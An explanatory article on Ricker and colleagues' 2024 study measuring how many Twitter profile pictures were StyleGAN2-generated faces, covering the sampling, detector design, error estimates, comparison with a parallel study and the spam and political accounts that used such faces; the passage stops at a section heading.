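# AI-Generated Faces in Twitter Profile Pictures (Ricker et al., 2024)

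## What did the study measure, and why profile pictures?

*AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024), by Jonas Ricker, Dennis Assenmacher, Thorsten Holz, Asja Fischer and Erwin Quiring, measures how many Twitter accounts use a realistic, computer-generated portrait of a nonexistent person as their profile picture. The researchers collected 14,989,385 profile pictures in March 2023, and their detector classed 7,723 of them (0.052%) as generated faces. They looked only for images from one generator, StyleGAN2, and did not estimate how many came from others.

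Ricker, Fischer and Quiring worked at Ruhr University Bochum, and Quiring also worked at ICSI, a research institute in Berkeley. Assenmacher worked at GESIS, a social science institute in Cologne, and Holz at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in April 2024. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *How Common Are Fake Profile Pictures on Twitter?*, the team presented it at RAID, a computer security conference, in Padua on 1 October 2024. The paper uses the name Twitter because the data was collected before the platform became X in July 2023.

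Before this study, researchers had published many laboratory tests of detectors for generated images, and investigators had exposed several networks of fake accounts that used generated faces. Neither kind of work measures prevalence, the share of accounts that show such a face. An investigator who finds fifty fake accounts in one network still doesn't know how many other networks exist.

### The image generator and the website

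StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator receives both real photographs and generated pictures and estimates whether each one is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to improve its estimates and the generator to produce pictures that the discriminator more often classifies as real. After training, the generator can produce a new face from each new list of random numbers without the discriminator.

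Researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA introduced the first StyleGAN in December 2018. Its generator builds a picture from coarse to fine, using control numbers that set large features at the early stages and fine detail at the later ones. StyleGAN2 followed in 2020 and removed some telltale blemishes, including a blob that tended to appear in the first version's pictures. NVIDIA trained both on Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of portraits from the photo site Flickr that its researchers had cropped and aligned so that every face sits in the same position. The generated faces share this alignment.

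Running such a model at home takes technical knowledge and sometimes special hardware. Visitors need neither to use thispersondoesnotexist.com, a free website that the software engineer Phillip Wang launched in February 2019. It shows a new generated face each time they reload the page. PetaPixel's *This Website Generates AI Portraits of People Who Don't Exist* (2019) quotes Wang as saying he paid for the site to "raise some public awareness for this technology." The site first used the original StyleGAN and, as Ricker and colleagues note, switched to StyleGAN2 shortly after its release.

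The study targeted the kind of faces Wang's site produced. Earlier investigations had pointed to the site as the source of most generated profile pictures on Twitter, and the alternatives were less convenient. Most other models had to run on the user's own machine, while a service like Midjourney charged money and might take several attempts to produce a usable portrait. This argument is plausible for early 2023, but the study does not test it.

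### Why fake accounts use generated faces

The old way to give a fake account a face was to use a stranger's photograph or a stock picture. A reverse image search exposes this by finding other pages where the picture appears, often including the original. A newly generated face has no original for the search to find. Goldstein and DiResta describe this advantage in *This salesperson does not exist* (2022), which reports 1,003 LinkedIn accounts with generated faces that companies were using to find sales prospects. They add that some commercial sites let customers choose the age, sex and ethnicity of a generated face, so that a fake account can blend into the community its operator wants to reach. The advantage lasts only while each face appears on a single account, because a second use creates a copy that a search can find.

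The first well-known case dates from December 2019, ten months after Wang's site opened. Facebook removed a network that promoted The BL, a US-based media company. Facebook linked the network to Epoch Media Group, another US media organization, and to people working for it in Vietnam. *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia, Vietnam and the US* (Gleicher, 2019) lists 610 Facebook accounts, 89 Pages, 156 Groups and 72 Instagram accounts. Fake accounts posed as Americans, joined political groups and posted The BL's material there.

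Descriptions of this case often confuse the size of the network with the number of fake faces. In *#OperationFFS*, Nimmo, Eib and colleagues (2019) nicknamed the network "Fake Face Swarm", but their figure of "over 900" includes pages and groups as well as accounts. Facebook wrote that "some" of the accounts had generated pictures. DFRLab (2019), the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group and a partner in the investigation, reported dozens of accounts with generated pictures and said that others used pictures from elsewhere online. It was still the first large-scale use of generated faces that the investigators knew of. Ricker and colleagues write that the network spent more than $9 million on advertisements promoting Donald Trump, but Gleicher puts all its advertising, including that of authentic accounts, at no more than $9.5 million and does not say that it all promoted Trump.

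Three years later the practice was routine. Nimmo and Agranovich (2022), in *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements*, reported that more than two-thirds of the influence operations (covert, coordinated efforts to sway public debate) that Facebook's parent company Meta removed that year included accounts with a probable GAN picture. The two Meta staff members suspected that the operators hoped to defeat outside investigators who rely on reverse image searches. They also wrote that a generated face gives no protection from Meta itself, because the company looks for suspicious behavior, not suspicious photographs. If so, a generated face helps against a journalist or a wary user with a search engine, but much less against a platform that can see account activity hidden from the public. In NPR's *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations*,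 Nimmo suggested that operators also have a simpler motive, since nobody complains about a stolen picture when the person in it does not exist.

### Can people tell?

All of this helps an operator only if the faces look real. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, showed 165 people sets of 20 pictures and asked them to label each one real or AI-generated. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pavão made the test deliberately hard by generating several Midjourney pictures for each real photograph and keeping the most convincing, reasoning that people who post such images also select them. The result therefore applies more to good Midjourney pictures from 2025 than to an unselected face from Wang's website.

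Two other experiments tested faces more like those on Twitter. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used StyleGAN3, the direct successor of StyleGAN2. Two groups of ordinary viewers recognized only 30% and 31% of the generated faces as fake, below the 50% expected from guessing. People with exceptional face-recognition skills recognized 41%. About five minutes of training, in which participants saw typical rendering faults and practised with feedback, helped both kinds of viewer do better. In the other experiment, by Sippo Rossi and colleagues (2023), participants judged whole profiles in an imitation of Twitter and got 48.9% right, according to Ricker and colleagues.

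Kim and Kim (2026), however, found in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* that 1,664 people distinguished portraits made by ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 from real photographs in the Flickr collection with an average accuracy of 85%. Many participants said they relied on skin texture or a painting-like look, and those who did scored somewhat better. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 88% for people in their twenties and 66% for people in their sixties on portraits of this kind. Human detection rates therefore depend on the generator, how the experimenter picked the images and who is looking.

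The evidence suggests that untrained users scrolling past a StyleGAN-family face would seldom notice that it was generated, though people who know what to look for have a better chance. GAN portraits often get symmetrical objects wrong, such as glasses and jewelry. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025) contrasts this weakness with Midjourney's accurate eyewear. Nimmo told NPR that after two or three hundred of these pictures "your eyeballs start to spot them." A generated face that an operator chose as a disguise can give a trained investigator a reason to look at the account more closely.

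### Whose pictures are in the sample

Twitter then offered researchers a live feed of a random 1% of all public tweets. From 7 to 15 March 2023, Ricker and colleagues downloaded the profile picture of each account whose tweets appeared in this feed, along with public details such as the account's creation date and number of followers. They left out accounts with Twitter's default picture, which makes the measured share of AI-generated faces slightly higher than it would be among all accounts in the feed. They kept all other pictures, including logos, pets and cartoons.

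Generated portraits can appear only in pictures that show a face, and the team's first filter found a large enough face in 43% of the sample. Not all of these pictures were human portraits, because the filter also detects drawn faces, animals and statues. In a trial on 1,000 random profile pictures, it passed 58% of those with a human face and 30% of those without one, which implies that more than a third of the pictures it passed showed no human face (own calculation). The 7,723 generated faces make up 0.12% of the 6,454,063 pictures that passed (own calculation), while the published 0.052% is their share of all accounts with a picture of any kind.

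The feed samples tweets rather than accounts, so accounts that tweeted often were far more likely to be included. Accounts with no public tweets in those nine days could not appear at all. This excludes people who only read, dormant accounts, accounts with private tweets, and fake accounts that exist only to increase someone's follower count. If the feed picks each tweet independently with a probability of 1%, an account with *n* tweets in the period has a probability of 1 − 0.99ⁿ of appearing at least once, which is 1% for one tweet, about 10% for ten and 63% for a hundred (own calculation).

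*Comparing Methods for Creating a National Random Sample of Twitter Users* (2024) found the same skew toward active users in practice. Of the four sampling methods it compared, the 1% stream produced the users with the most tweets, almost 20,000 on average. For a smaller parallel study, *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024) drew 254,275 users from the same stream on a single day, 1 June 2023. They also describe their sample as active users.

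The stream tends to miss quiet accounts, but it is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the result. The paper uses "fake-image account" for any account whose picture the detector classed as generated, whether or not the account itself is fake. The median fake-image account had posted 0.95 tweets a day over its lifetime, against 3.68 for the other accounts, so the true share among everyone who tweeted that week may have been somewhat above 0.052%. However, 503 of the fake-image accounts had averaged more than 50 tweets a day, and the stream would catch nearly all accounts that tweet at that rate.

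The 0.052% figure describes accounts that had set a profile picture and tweeted publicly during the collection period in March 2023, with frequent tweeters over-represented. The data therefore don't support multiplying it by the number of registered Twitter accounts to estimate a total. A different week might also have given a different result. The data were collected a few months after Elon Musk took over the company, and Ricker and colleagues think generated faces may have become more common since the takeover. They could not repeat the measurement to check, because Twitter restricted access to its data in June 2023.

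## How were the generated faces found, and how far can the count be trusted?

Fifteen million pictures were too many to check by hand, so Ricker and colleagues trained a neural network to detect faces of the kind that thispersondoesnotexist.com produced. The network had to raise very few false alarms, because only about one account in 1,900 turned out to have such a face (own calculation). At that rate, mistaking even a small share of real photographs for generated ones could produce more false detections than correct ones.

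### Training the detector

The researchers downloaded 10,000 faces from the website and took 10,000 real portraits from Flickr-Faces-HQ, StyleGAN2's training collection. The faces in both groups are aligned the same way, so a network has to rely on subtler differences than the position of the face. They also saved the real portraits with the website's compression settings to keep the network from just learning to tell two file types apart.

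They then set all 20,000 pictures as Twitter profile pictures, one after another, and downloaded them again. Twitter shrank pictures uploaded through a browser to 400 by 400 pixels and compressed them, which can erase the faint traces a generator leaves. The network therefore trained on pictures processed in the same way as those it would later classify.

Another 10,000 pictures came from the accounts in the sample with the most followers. The team assumed these were real, since popular users have little reason to hide their identity with a generated face. Including them showed the network ordinary Twitter pictures, which vary far more in pose and background than the Flickr portraits.

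A pre-filter kept only pictures from the main sample in which the distance between a face's eyes was at least a tenth of the picture's size. It removed 8,535,322 pictures and left about 6.45 million. This saved computing time and excluded logos and plain colors, which a network trained only on faces might have misclassified. All 1,000 website faces in a test passed the filter, but it would remove a generated face that someone had pasted small into a larger picture.

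The classifier is a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network with 50 layers. The team took a version already trained to recognize everyday objects and retrained it to score each picture from 0 (real) to 1 (generated). They used 8,500 real and 8,500 generated pictures for training and held back another 1,000 of each for testing.

The researchers compared detectors by AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen generated picture higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

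Three ready-made detectors reached AUCs of 0.83, 0.95 and 1.00 on the original pictures, but only 0.64, 0.73 and 0.92 after the pictures had passed through Twitter, so much of their error on the processed pictures came from Twitter's processing. The researchers' own classifier reached 0.9998 on the processed pictures, and 0.9997 when they imitated users who zoom in on a picture while uploading it.

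Shrinking the original training pictures to Twitter's size also helped, and a variant of the classifier trained only on these shrunken pictures reached 0.9971. Passing the training pictures through Twitter instead cut the chance that a real picture outscores a generated one from 29 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 (own calculation), which is a large difference over millions of pictures.

### Setting the threshold

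The team needed a threshold to count the generated pictures, meaning a score above which a picture is classed as generated. The AUC doesn't provide one, so they had to choose it using Twitter pictures they already knew to be real or generated.

Ricker et al. drew a random tenth of the sample (1,498,938 pictures), sorted it by the classifier's score and labeled the top 1,000 by hand. Labeling 1,000 random pictures would have been useless, because they would have found only about one generated face per 2,000 pictures (own calculation).

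People are poor at judging these faces by eye, so the annotators had two aids. One was a facial alignment check, a program that tested whether the eyes, ears, nose and mouth were close to their usual positions in StyleGAN2 faces. All 1,000 website faces passed this test, but only 35 of 1,000 random Twitter pictures did.

The other aid was GAN inversion, in which a program searches for the input numbers that would make StyleGAN2 reproduce a given picture. If StyleGAN2 made the picture, the reproduction is usually almost exact, including the background. The reproduction of a real photograph tends to have a slightly blurred face and the wrong background. An annotator who had practised on 900 pictures compared 100 new ones with their reproductions and correctly sorted 99 as real or generated.

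The team checked the pictures by hand and judged 725 to be generated and 185 to be real, but could not decide on 90. Most of the 90 resembled the website's faces but either had no clear faults or had been heavily edited. Others seemed to come from a different generator.

The researchers set the unsure pictures aside and split the other 910 in half. They used one half to find the threshold that best balanced missing generated faces against flagging real ones, and got 0.99. The threshold is so high because nearly all the generated faces scored almost exactly 1, while the scores of the real pictures were spread out below that.

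The team used the other half to measure the error rates. The detector missed 3.03% of the generated faces (the false negative rate), and 1.4% of the pictures it flagged were real (the false discovery rate). The team also tested the detector on 1,420 Twitter pictures that Yang and colleagues had documented as GAN-generated, and it missed 39 (2.75%).

### Why a small error rate can ruin a count

A detector that wrongly flags only one real picture in a thousand would raise about 6,450 false alarms among the 6.45 million pictures that passed the pre-filter (own calculation), nearly as many as the 7,723 detections the study reports. Even if there were 7,723 generated faces and the detector found them all, about 45% of the pictures it flagged would be real. This problem is easy to miss in most laboratory tests because they use similar numbers of real and generated pictures.

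*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* reports that Claude Fable 5, one of the best models tested, recognized all 132 generated portraits but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI-generated. At that rate, there would be almost 1.5 million false alarms in the Twitter sample (own calculation), and the generated faces would be hard to find among them.

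Ricker and colleagues' detector did far better. If 1.4% of its 7,723 detections are wrong, it flagged about 108 real pictures out of more than six million, or roughly one in 60,000 (own calculation). A detector can reach such a low rate when it is built for a single kind of face in the exact form Twitter served.

Correcting the count for the two published error rates leaves the prevalence at 0.052%, because the errors nearly cancel. Subtracting 1.4% for false alarms leaves about 7,615 generated faces, and adding the 3.03% that the detector missed gives about 7,850 (own calculation).

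### How good are the error estimates?

The accuracy of this correction depends on two error rates, both estimated from few pictures. The published percentages are consistent with 11 misses among 363 generated faces and 5 false alarms among 357 flagged pictures. Allowing only for chance, the true miss rate could be from about 1.7% to 5.3%, and the true false discovery rate from about 0.6% to 3.2% (own calculations).

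A bigger worry for the miss rate is that the team labeled only pictures the classifier had scored highly, so a generated face with a very low score could never be counted as a miss. Ricker and colleagues acknowledge this bias but note that the 1,000 labeled pictures included scores as low as 0.33, and only 3 of 1,000 website faces in their tests scored lower. That is reassuring about faces that people uploaded more or less as the website delivered them, but it provides little evidence about heavily edited ones. The researchers accept that unusual processing might get a picture past the detector.

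The 1,420 documented fakes provide only a limited independent check, because 1,066 of them belonged to a single campaign, whose operators may well have prepared all their pictures in the same way. If all 39 misses were among the other 354 accounts, the miss rate there would be 11%, but even that rate would raise the prevalence only to about 0.057% (own calculations). Yang and colleagues had also relied partly on the typical eye position to recognize these faces, so the collection probably contains few that users had cropped or tilted.

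The selection of the 1,000 pictures that the team labeled does not bias the false discovery rate, because they include every picture in the random tenth that scored above the threshold. But leaving out the 90 unsure pictures could make the rate too low. With 7,723 pictures in the final count, a random tenth should contain about 772 flagged pictures, but the error rates imply only about 714 among those with a definite label. The gap suggests that around 60 of the unsure pictures also scored above the threshold and went into the final count, though chance could explain part of it. If none of them was generated, the false discovery rate would be about 9% rather than 1.4% (own calculations).

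A side test in the paper also gives some evidence that 1.4% is too low. The team looked at 440 flagged pictures whose eyes were not in the usual StyleGAN2 position and judged 303 of them to be definitely or very likely generated. The other 137 make up 1.8% of all detections (own calculation). Some of these may also be generated, because the annotators had to judge them without inversion, which doesn't work on misaligned faces.

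These uncertainties don't change the order of magnitude. Counting only the 725 definite fakes in the random tenth gives a prevalence of 0.048%, and adding all 90 unsure pictures gives 0.054% (own calculation). The true prevalence of StyleGAN2 faces would reach 0.1% only if the detector had missed about half of them, and the tests gave no evidence of that.

### A second count, by eye position

Yang and colleagues reached a similar figure with a much simpler method. They relied on the fixed eye position of GAN portraits and trained no classifier. A face-recognition program located both eyes in each picture, with coordinates running from 0 to 1 across its width and height. The researchers added up the distances of the two eyes from their expected positions and divided by 2√2, the largest value the sum can take. They counted a picture as a candidate if the result was below 0.02. On a 400-pixel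 picture, the eyes can therefore be up to about 11 pixels from their expected positions on average (own calculation).

This rule caught 99.4% of the 1,420 documented fakes, but it also flags many real people whose eyes happen to be in the same position. It flagged 1,181 of 254,275 users, and two of the researchers inspected each candidate. Both rated 54 as highly likely to be generated and 113 as at least likely. Dividing these counts by the number of users gives the published range of 0.021% to 0.044%, which Yang and colleagues call a lower bound.

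The lower end is probably too low. A face counted as "highly likely" only if it had visible faults, such as an earring that merges with the ear, and the annotators had found clear faults in just 60% of the documented fakes they examined. The upper end is close to 0.052%. It is based on only 113 faces, so the true share could be between about 0.037% and 0.053% by chance alone (own calculation). That range includes 0.052%, so the two studies hardly disagree.

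The remaining difference has several possible causes. Ricker and colleagues, unlike Yang and colleagues, excluded accounts with Twitter's default picture from the total. The eye rule also misses faces that users have cropped, stretched or tilted, and the 440 misaligned pictures in the larger study show that some users do this. Timing may also matter, because the March sample contained a spam network of about 2,000 accounts that may no longer have been tweeting when Yang and colleagues collected their data in June. Without this network, the prevalence in the March sample would have been about 0.038% (own calculation).

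Ricker and colleagues criticize the eye-position method for a false discovery rate of 85.86%, but this doesn't match the published counts. If 113 of the 1,181 candidates were generated, 1,068 were not, which gives a rate of 90.4%, or 95.4% if only the 54 clearest cases count. The 85.86% figure results only from adding the 54 to the 113, which already include them (own calculations).

The criticism is right about the eye rule but doesn't apply to the prevalence estimate, because Yang and colleagues removed the false candidates by hand before they calculated it. Their method does scale poorly, however. When Ricker and colleagues tried the eye rule on 150,000 of their own pictures, it returned 730 candidates. At that rate, they would have had to inspect about 73,000 pictures in the full sample.

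### Why only StyleGAN2?

Both studies looked for faces made by GANs, and the larger study looked for faces from only one GAN. Ricker and colleagues chose this narrow focus partly because Wang's website was popular. They also preferred a very reliable detector for one kind of generated image to a poor one for all kinds, because detecting every kind after a platform has compressed it was an unsolved problem. Their 0.052% is therefore a minimum for generated faces of all kinds, subject to the small errors described above. It is unknown how far the true figure exceeded this minimum in March 2023.

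In *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) measured how badly such a specialized detector can do on images from other generators. They assembled 600,000 images, including 180,000 copies they had shared on Facebook, X and Telegram. Some of the generated images came from the three StyleGAN versions and the rest from diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a picture that matches a written description. They trained six detectors on unshared images from two generators, StyleGAN2 and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion XL, and tested them on everything else.

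The table shows how three of the detectors performed on images shared on X. The first is a modified ResNet-50, similar in design to the Twitter study's classifier. The second, NPR, looks for relations between neighboring pixels. The third builds on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions.

| Images shared on X | ResNet-50 | NPR | CLIP-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, detected | 93% | 0% | 98% |
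| StyleGAN2, detected | 100% | 4% | 91% |
| StyleGAN3, detected | 1% | 0% | 97% |
| Stable Diffusion XL, detected | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, detected | 51% | 12% | 84% |
| FLUX.1, detected | 94% | 18% | 98% |
| Real Flickr portraits, wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Other real photographs, wrongly flagged | 2% | 0% | 1% |

The ResNet-50 detector found every StyleGAN2 face but almost no StyleGAN3 faces, even though the two generators are closely related. If the Twitter classifier behaves the same way, its count may include some faces from the original StyleGAN but would leave out nearly all from StyleGAN3. The NPR detector caught every StyleGAN2 image before the images were shared and 4% afterwards, a much steeper drop than the ready-made detectors showed in the Twitter study.

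The CLIP-based detector performed best on unfamiliar generators, but it wrongly flagged 1% to 7% of the real photographs. For the pictures that passed the Twitter study's pre-filter, that would mean 65,000 to 450,000 false alarms (own calculation). A detector broad enough to count all generated faces would thus have flagged far more real photographs than generated ones.

Newer detectors have not removed this obstacle. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 systems on 638 genuine photographs and 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online. Most of the AI images were news-like scenes rather than portraits. The ten dedicated visual detectors caught 28% of the AI images on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. The best system overall, the general-purpose model Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% and wrongly flagged 1.6%.

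Portraits are easier to judge. In the test where Claude Fable 5 raised many false alarms, GPT-5.6 Sol judged 92.8% of the pictures correctly, with real and generated ones weighted equally. It raised no false alarms in a pilot run at its highest reasoning setting. But the main test contained only 66 real photographs. A count like the one on Twitter needs a false alarm rate far below one in a thousand, and showing that a model achieves this would require many thousands of real profile pictures.

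## What were the accounts with generated faces doing?

About a quarter of the 7,723 fake-image accounts belonged to a single spam network set up within five days in February 2023. Many of the others advertised cryptocurrency or escort services, and some argued about politics. Ricker and colleagues based these findings on the accounts' public statistics, their tweets and a later check of which ones Twitter had suspended.

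### New accounts with few followers

The researchers compared the fake-image accounts with all the other accounts in the sample, which they called "real-image accounts" even when the picture was a pet or a logo.

| | Fake-image accounts | Real-image accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Followers, median (mean) | 60 (393) | 165 (5,086) |
| Accounts followed, median (mean) | 21 (283) | 262 (760) |
| Tweets, median (mean) | 112 (3,159) | 3,450 (17,096) |
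| Opened in 2023 | 52.38% | 6.22% |
| Suspended nine months later | 52.07% | 5.01% |

The last figure for real-image accounts comes from a random 7,723 of them.

The fake-image accounts had fewer followers and tweets partly because they were newer. An account opened in February has had little time by March to attract followers or write thousands of tweets. Age doesn't explain the whole gap in tweets, because the median fake-image account also posted less per day. The study didn't compare follower counts between accounts of the same age, so it's unknown how much of that gap would remain.

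The medians also don't show how widely the fake-image accounts differed from one another. A quarter of them had posted ten tweets or fewer, and 1,063 had no followers. Another 503 averaged more than 50 tweets a day, which raised the group's mean to 12.9 tweets a day, slightly above the 11.5 for real-image accounts.

### What the suspensions mean

The accounts' newness also explains some of the suspensions. *How does Twitter account moderation work?* (Pierri, Luceri and colleagues, 2022) followed accounts that tweeted about Russia's invasion of Ukraine or the French presidential election. By late May 2022, Twitter had suspended 14% of the accounts created during the collection of tweets about the war and 8.8% of those created during the election collection. For older accounts, the rates were 1.2% and 0.7%, so Twitter was about 12 to 13 times as likely to suspend a new account as an older one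 (own calculations).

If that ratio still held in 2023, Twitter would have suspended about 20% of ordinary accounts as young as the fake-image accounts (own calculation). This is a rough estimate, because the company had changed owners in between and Pierri and colleagues checked for suspensions after weeks, not nine months. Still, 52% is so far above 20% that account age is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference.

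Twitter doesn't publish its reasons for suspending individual accounts, but the profile picture itself may have been one of them. Twitter's *Misleading and deceptive identities policy*, as worded in May 2024, classed an account as deceptive if it used a computer-generated image of a person to pose as someone who doesn't exist. So an account could break the rules with its generated face and invented name alone, regardless of what it tweeted.

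Suspension is also an imperfect sign of spam. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano et al., 2026) identified 734,173 Chinese-language accounts that mostly posted the same texts as one another, and found that X had suspended 96.79% of them. But X had also suspended 22% of a sample of Chinese-language accounts that did not fit this pattern. The paper treats suspensions as supporting evidence and warns against using them to measure a detector's accuracy.

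### The February network

The clearest sign of organization was that 1,996 of the fake-image accounts had exactly 106 followers. It was also odd that 2,175 of the fake-image accounts followed exactly two accounts.

Ricker and colleagues found the same network through the tweets. They identified 1,579 accounts posting English tweets with an identical structure: a mention of a Twitter user, a meaningless string of English words, a Chinese hashtag meaning "This is really useful" and a link. All but three of these accounts were opened between 16 and 20 February 2023, with up to 754 opened on a single day. About 95% had exactly 106 followers, and about 95% followed exactly two accounts.

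The accounts' usernames combined German-sounding first and last names, often followed by digits, as in GuntherForstner86. But two-thirds of the accounts gave Saudi Arabia as their location and shared one Arabic display name, which advertised a discount code for the online shops Noon and Namshi. The profile descriptions were gibberish, such as "Personal west service street laugh small."

The team found the same hashtag, links and profile oddities among 1,806 accounts that tweeted in Arabic, mostly about books and authors. Together, the English and Arabic groups far outnumber the 1,996 accounts with 106 followers, so many accounts must have posted in both languages (own inference).

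The network also reused its faces. To find copies, the researchers reduced each picture to a perceptual hash, a string of 64 bits that describes its coarse pattern of light and dark. Two copies of a picture get nearly the same hash even if Twitter has compressed them differently. They grouped pictures whose hashes differed in at most three bits, and found that 99% of the accounts with the English gibberish had the same face as another fake-image account.

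The 7,723 accounts included 540 groups of copied pictures, with an average of 4.88 pictures per group, and the most popular faces each appeared on 18 profiles. The accounts therefore used only about 5,600 different faces (own calculation). Reusing a face loses the protection that a new one offers against reverse image search, even though getting a new one only requires reloading the website.

If the team had collected its data a month earlier, the network would not have existed yet, and the prevalence would probably have been closer to 0.038% than 0.052%.

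The network doesn't explain everything unusual about the fake-image accounts. Even if Twitter suspended all 1,996 accounts with 106 followers, about 35% of the remaining fake-image accounts were also suspended, and about 36% of the remaining ones had opened in 2023 (own calculations). Both shares are far above those of the real-image accounts. The median follower count would be lower without the network, because 106 is above the median of 60.

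Twitter was slow to remove these accounts. The youngest were about two weeks old when the sampling began on 7 March, and all of them were still tweeting during the collection period. By comparison, the new accounts that Twitter suspended in Pierri and colleagues' data had a median lifespan of one day.

### What the tweets were about

To see what the rest were posting, Ricker and colleagues used an archive of Twitter's 1% stream that ran until June 2023. It contained 111,165 tweets that the fake-image accounts had posted that year. A language model turned each tweet into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity of two embeddings **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them, **a**·**b** / (|**a**||**b**|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

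A program then went through the tweets and added each one to an existing cluster if the similarity was at least 0.6, or started a new cluster if it wasn't. The researchers ignored clusters with fewer than 50 tweets, looked through the rest by hand and described their common themes. They used machine translation for Turkish and Arabic and asked native speakers about unclear phrases.

Clustering tweets is good at finding spam because a thousand copies of one template form a large cluster. The same number of tweets from people arguing about an election in their own words may form many small clusters or none. As the researchers point out, the results therefore show which themes were common but not each theme's share of the tweets.

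Ricker et al. looked separately at accounts that Twitter had suspended or their owners had deactivated within nine months. These accounts produced half of all the tweets, including 88% of the Turkish tweets and 96% of the Arabic ones.

Half of the English tweets from accounts that had disappeared were gibberish from the February network. Most of the other clusters promoted giveaways, often of cryptocurrency, or illegal streams of soccer matches. Some linked to pornographic websites and Telegram groups.

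The Turkish tweets came from 932 accounts that had disappeared, and nearly all of the tweets advertised pornography or escort services. The clusters differed mainly in which city the tweets mentioned. These accounts also look mass-produced. Of the 932, 86% were created within one month, and 47% used the same face as another account. Their usernames followed the February network's pattern, with Turkish names in place of German ones.

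English-language accounts that survived also promoted cryptocurrency, stocks, giveaways and pornography, but some of their posts were about contentious political subjects, including the war in Ukraine, elections, COVID-19 and vaccines. The researchers didn't report clusters of political tweets among the accounts that had disappeared. Twitter may have removed spammers more readily than political accounts, or the clustering may just have missed political tweets with varied wording.

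### A closer look at the survivors

The team returned to the surviving accounts in February and March 2024. Twitter's restrictions by then prevented automated analysis, so two annotators visited 1,000 randomly chosen profiles and sorted each by the topic of its latest tweets. They agreed well (Cohen's kappa was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) and revisited the accounts they had sorted differently.

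Politics was the largest category, with 36.1% of the accounts. Finance, mostly cryptocurrency, followed with 33.1%. Another 5.1% promoted websites or products, and 4.3% posted explicit content or advertised escorts. The remaining 21.4% covered other topics or had an empty timeline.

Twitter had suspended about 4,020 of the 7,723 accounts, so at most about 3,700 remained, and fewer if some owners had deactivated theirs. If 36.1% of the remaining accounts were political, at most about 1,300 were, or 0.009% of the whole sample (own calculation). The suspended accounts may have included more political ones, although most suspended accounts probably belonged to the February network or the Turkish advertisers.

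The annotators recorded what an account tweeted about, but not whether its claims were true or whether anyone was directing it, so an account that tweeted about politics wasn't necessarily spreading disinformation. They also didn't sort a comparison group of accounts with real profile pictures, so it's unclear whether 36.1% is unusually high for people still active on X in early 2024.

### Accounts that investigators had already caught

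Yang and colleagues give more detail on individual schemes, because they started from 1,420 accounts that they or another Twitter user had already identified as inauthentic. In one group, 246 accounts replied to strangers with forged screenshots of Elon Musk's Twitter feed, in which he appeared to tell readers to search Google for certain keywords. Searching for those keywords led to scam websites.

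The largest group, with 1,066 accounts, retweeted the same accounts in a coordinated way. The five it retweeted most were Elon Musk, Donald Trump Jr., Fox News, the official account of the US president (then Joe Biden) and Crunchyroll, an anime distributor. Yang and colleagues couldn't work out a motive. The first three would fit a right-wing campaign, but the other two would not. The operators may have retweeted popular accounts just to make their own look active.

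Another 67 accounts used ChatGPT to write humanlike replies. The researchers found them because some had posted phrases like "as an AI language model", which the chatbot tended to produce when it declined a request. This search would miss operators who filter out such phrases, so it can't show how common the practice was. A standard bot detector rated 75.2% of all 1,420 accounts as likely bots.

These cases show what people have done with generated faces, but not how often. Yang and colleagues studied only a few groups of accounts, which had been noticed because they behaved suspiciously, and they caution that other accounts may behave differently.

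### Coordination and motive

The evidence for coordination is strong. About 1,500 accounts were opened in the same five days, had exactly 106 followers each and posted nonsense with the same Chinese hashtag, which is very hard to explain if unrelated people ran them. In a Ruhr University Bochum press release, Ricker calls the creation of hundreds of accounts within hours "a clear indication that they weren't real users."

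The purpose of the February network is much less certain. Ricker and colleagues suggest that the links in the English tweets led to malicious websites and those in the Arabic tweets to the shops mentioned in the display name, but they couldn't check either idea because the links no longer worked. Gibberish is not unusual in spam. In Ichikawa and colleagues' much larger collection, nearly 30% of the posts had no recoverable message, and fewer than four in 10,000 made political claims. However, that study covers only crude, repetitive posting and didn't look at profile pictures.

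In the press release, Ricker says "We can only speculate" about motive but thinks it fair to assume that some accounts existed to spread disinformation and political propaganda, which is plausible. Elsewhere in the release, Ricker says that "many" are fake profiles spreading material such as propaganda and conspiracy theories. The published analysis gives less support to this stronger claim, because the large networks it documents posted gibberish and escort advertising, and nobody systematically checked the political tweets for false claims.

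A generated face doesn't prove that an account is fake, as Ricker and colleagues acknowledge. People can use one to discuss politics or cryptocurrency without showing their own face, and X's current rules forbid AI-generated profile photos only when they are used to deceive others. An account may also be fake even if Twitter hasn't suspended it. By December 2023, Twitter had suspended all 1,066 accounts in the retweeting group that Yang and colleagues studied, but only 14.9% of the other fake accounts they documented.

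## Does the low figure answer fears about disinformation built on synthetic media?

The low figure doesn't rule out heavy use of generated faces in propaganda. They appeared on one account in 1,900, and many of those accounts were spammers. But influence operations run only a tiny share of accounts, so generated faces could be rare on Twitter as a whole and still common in those operations. The study also looked only at profile pictures, and it didn't measure how many people saw the accounts or believed them.

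### Two readings of 0.052%

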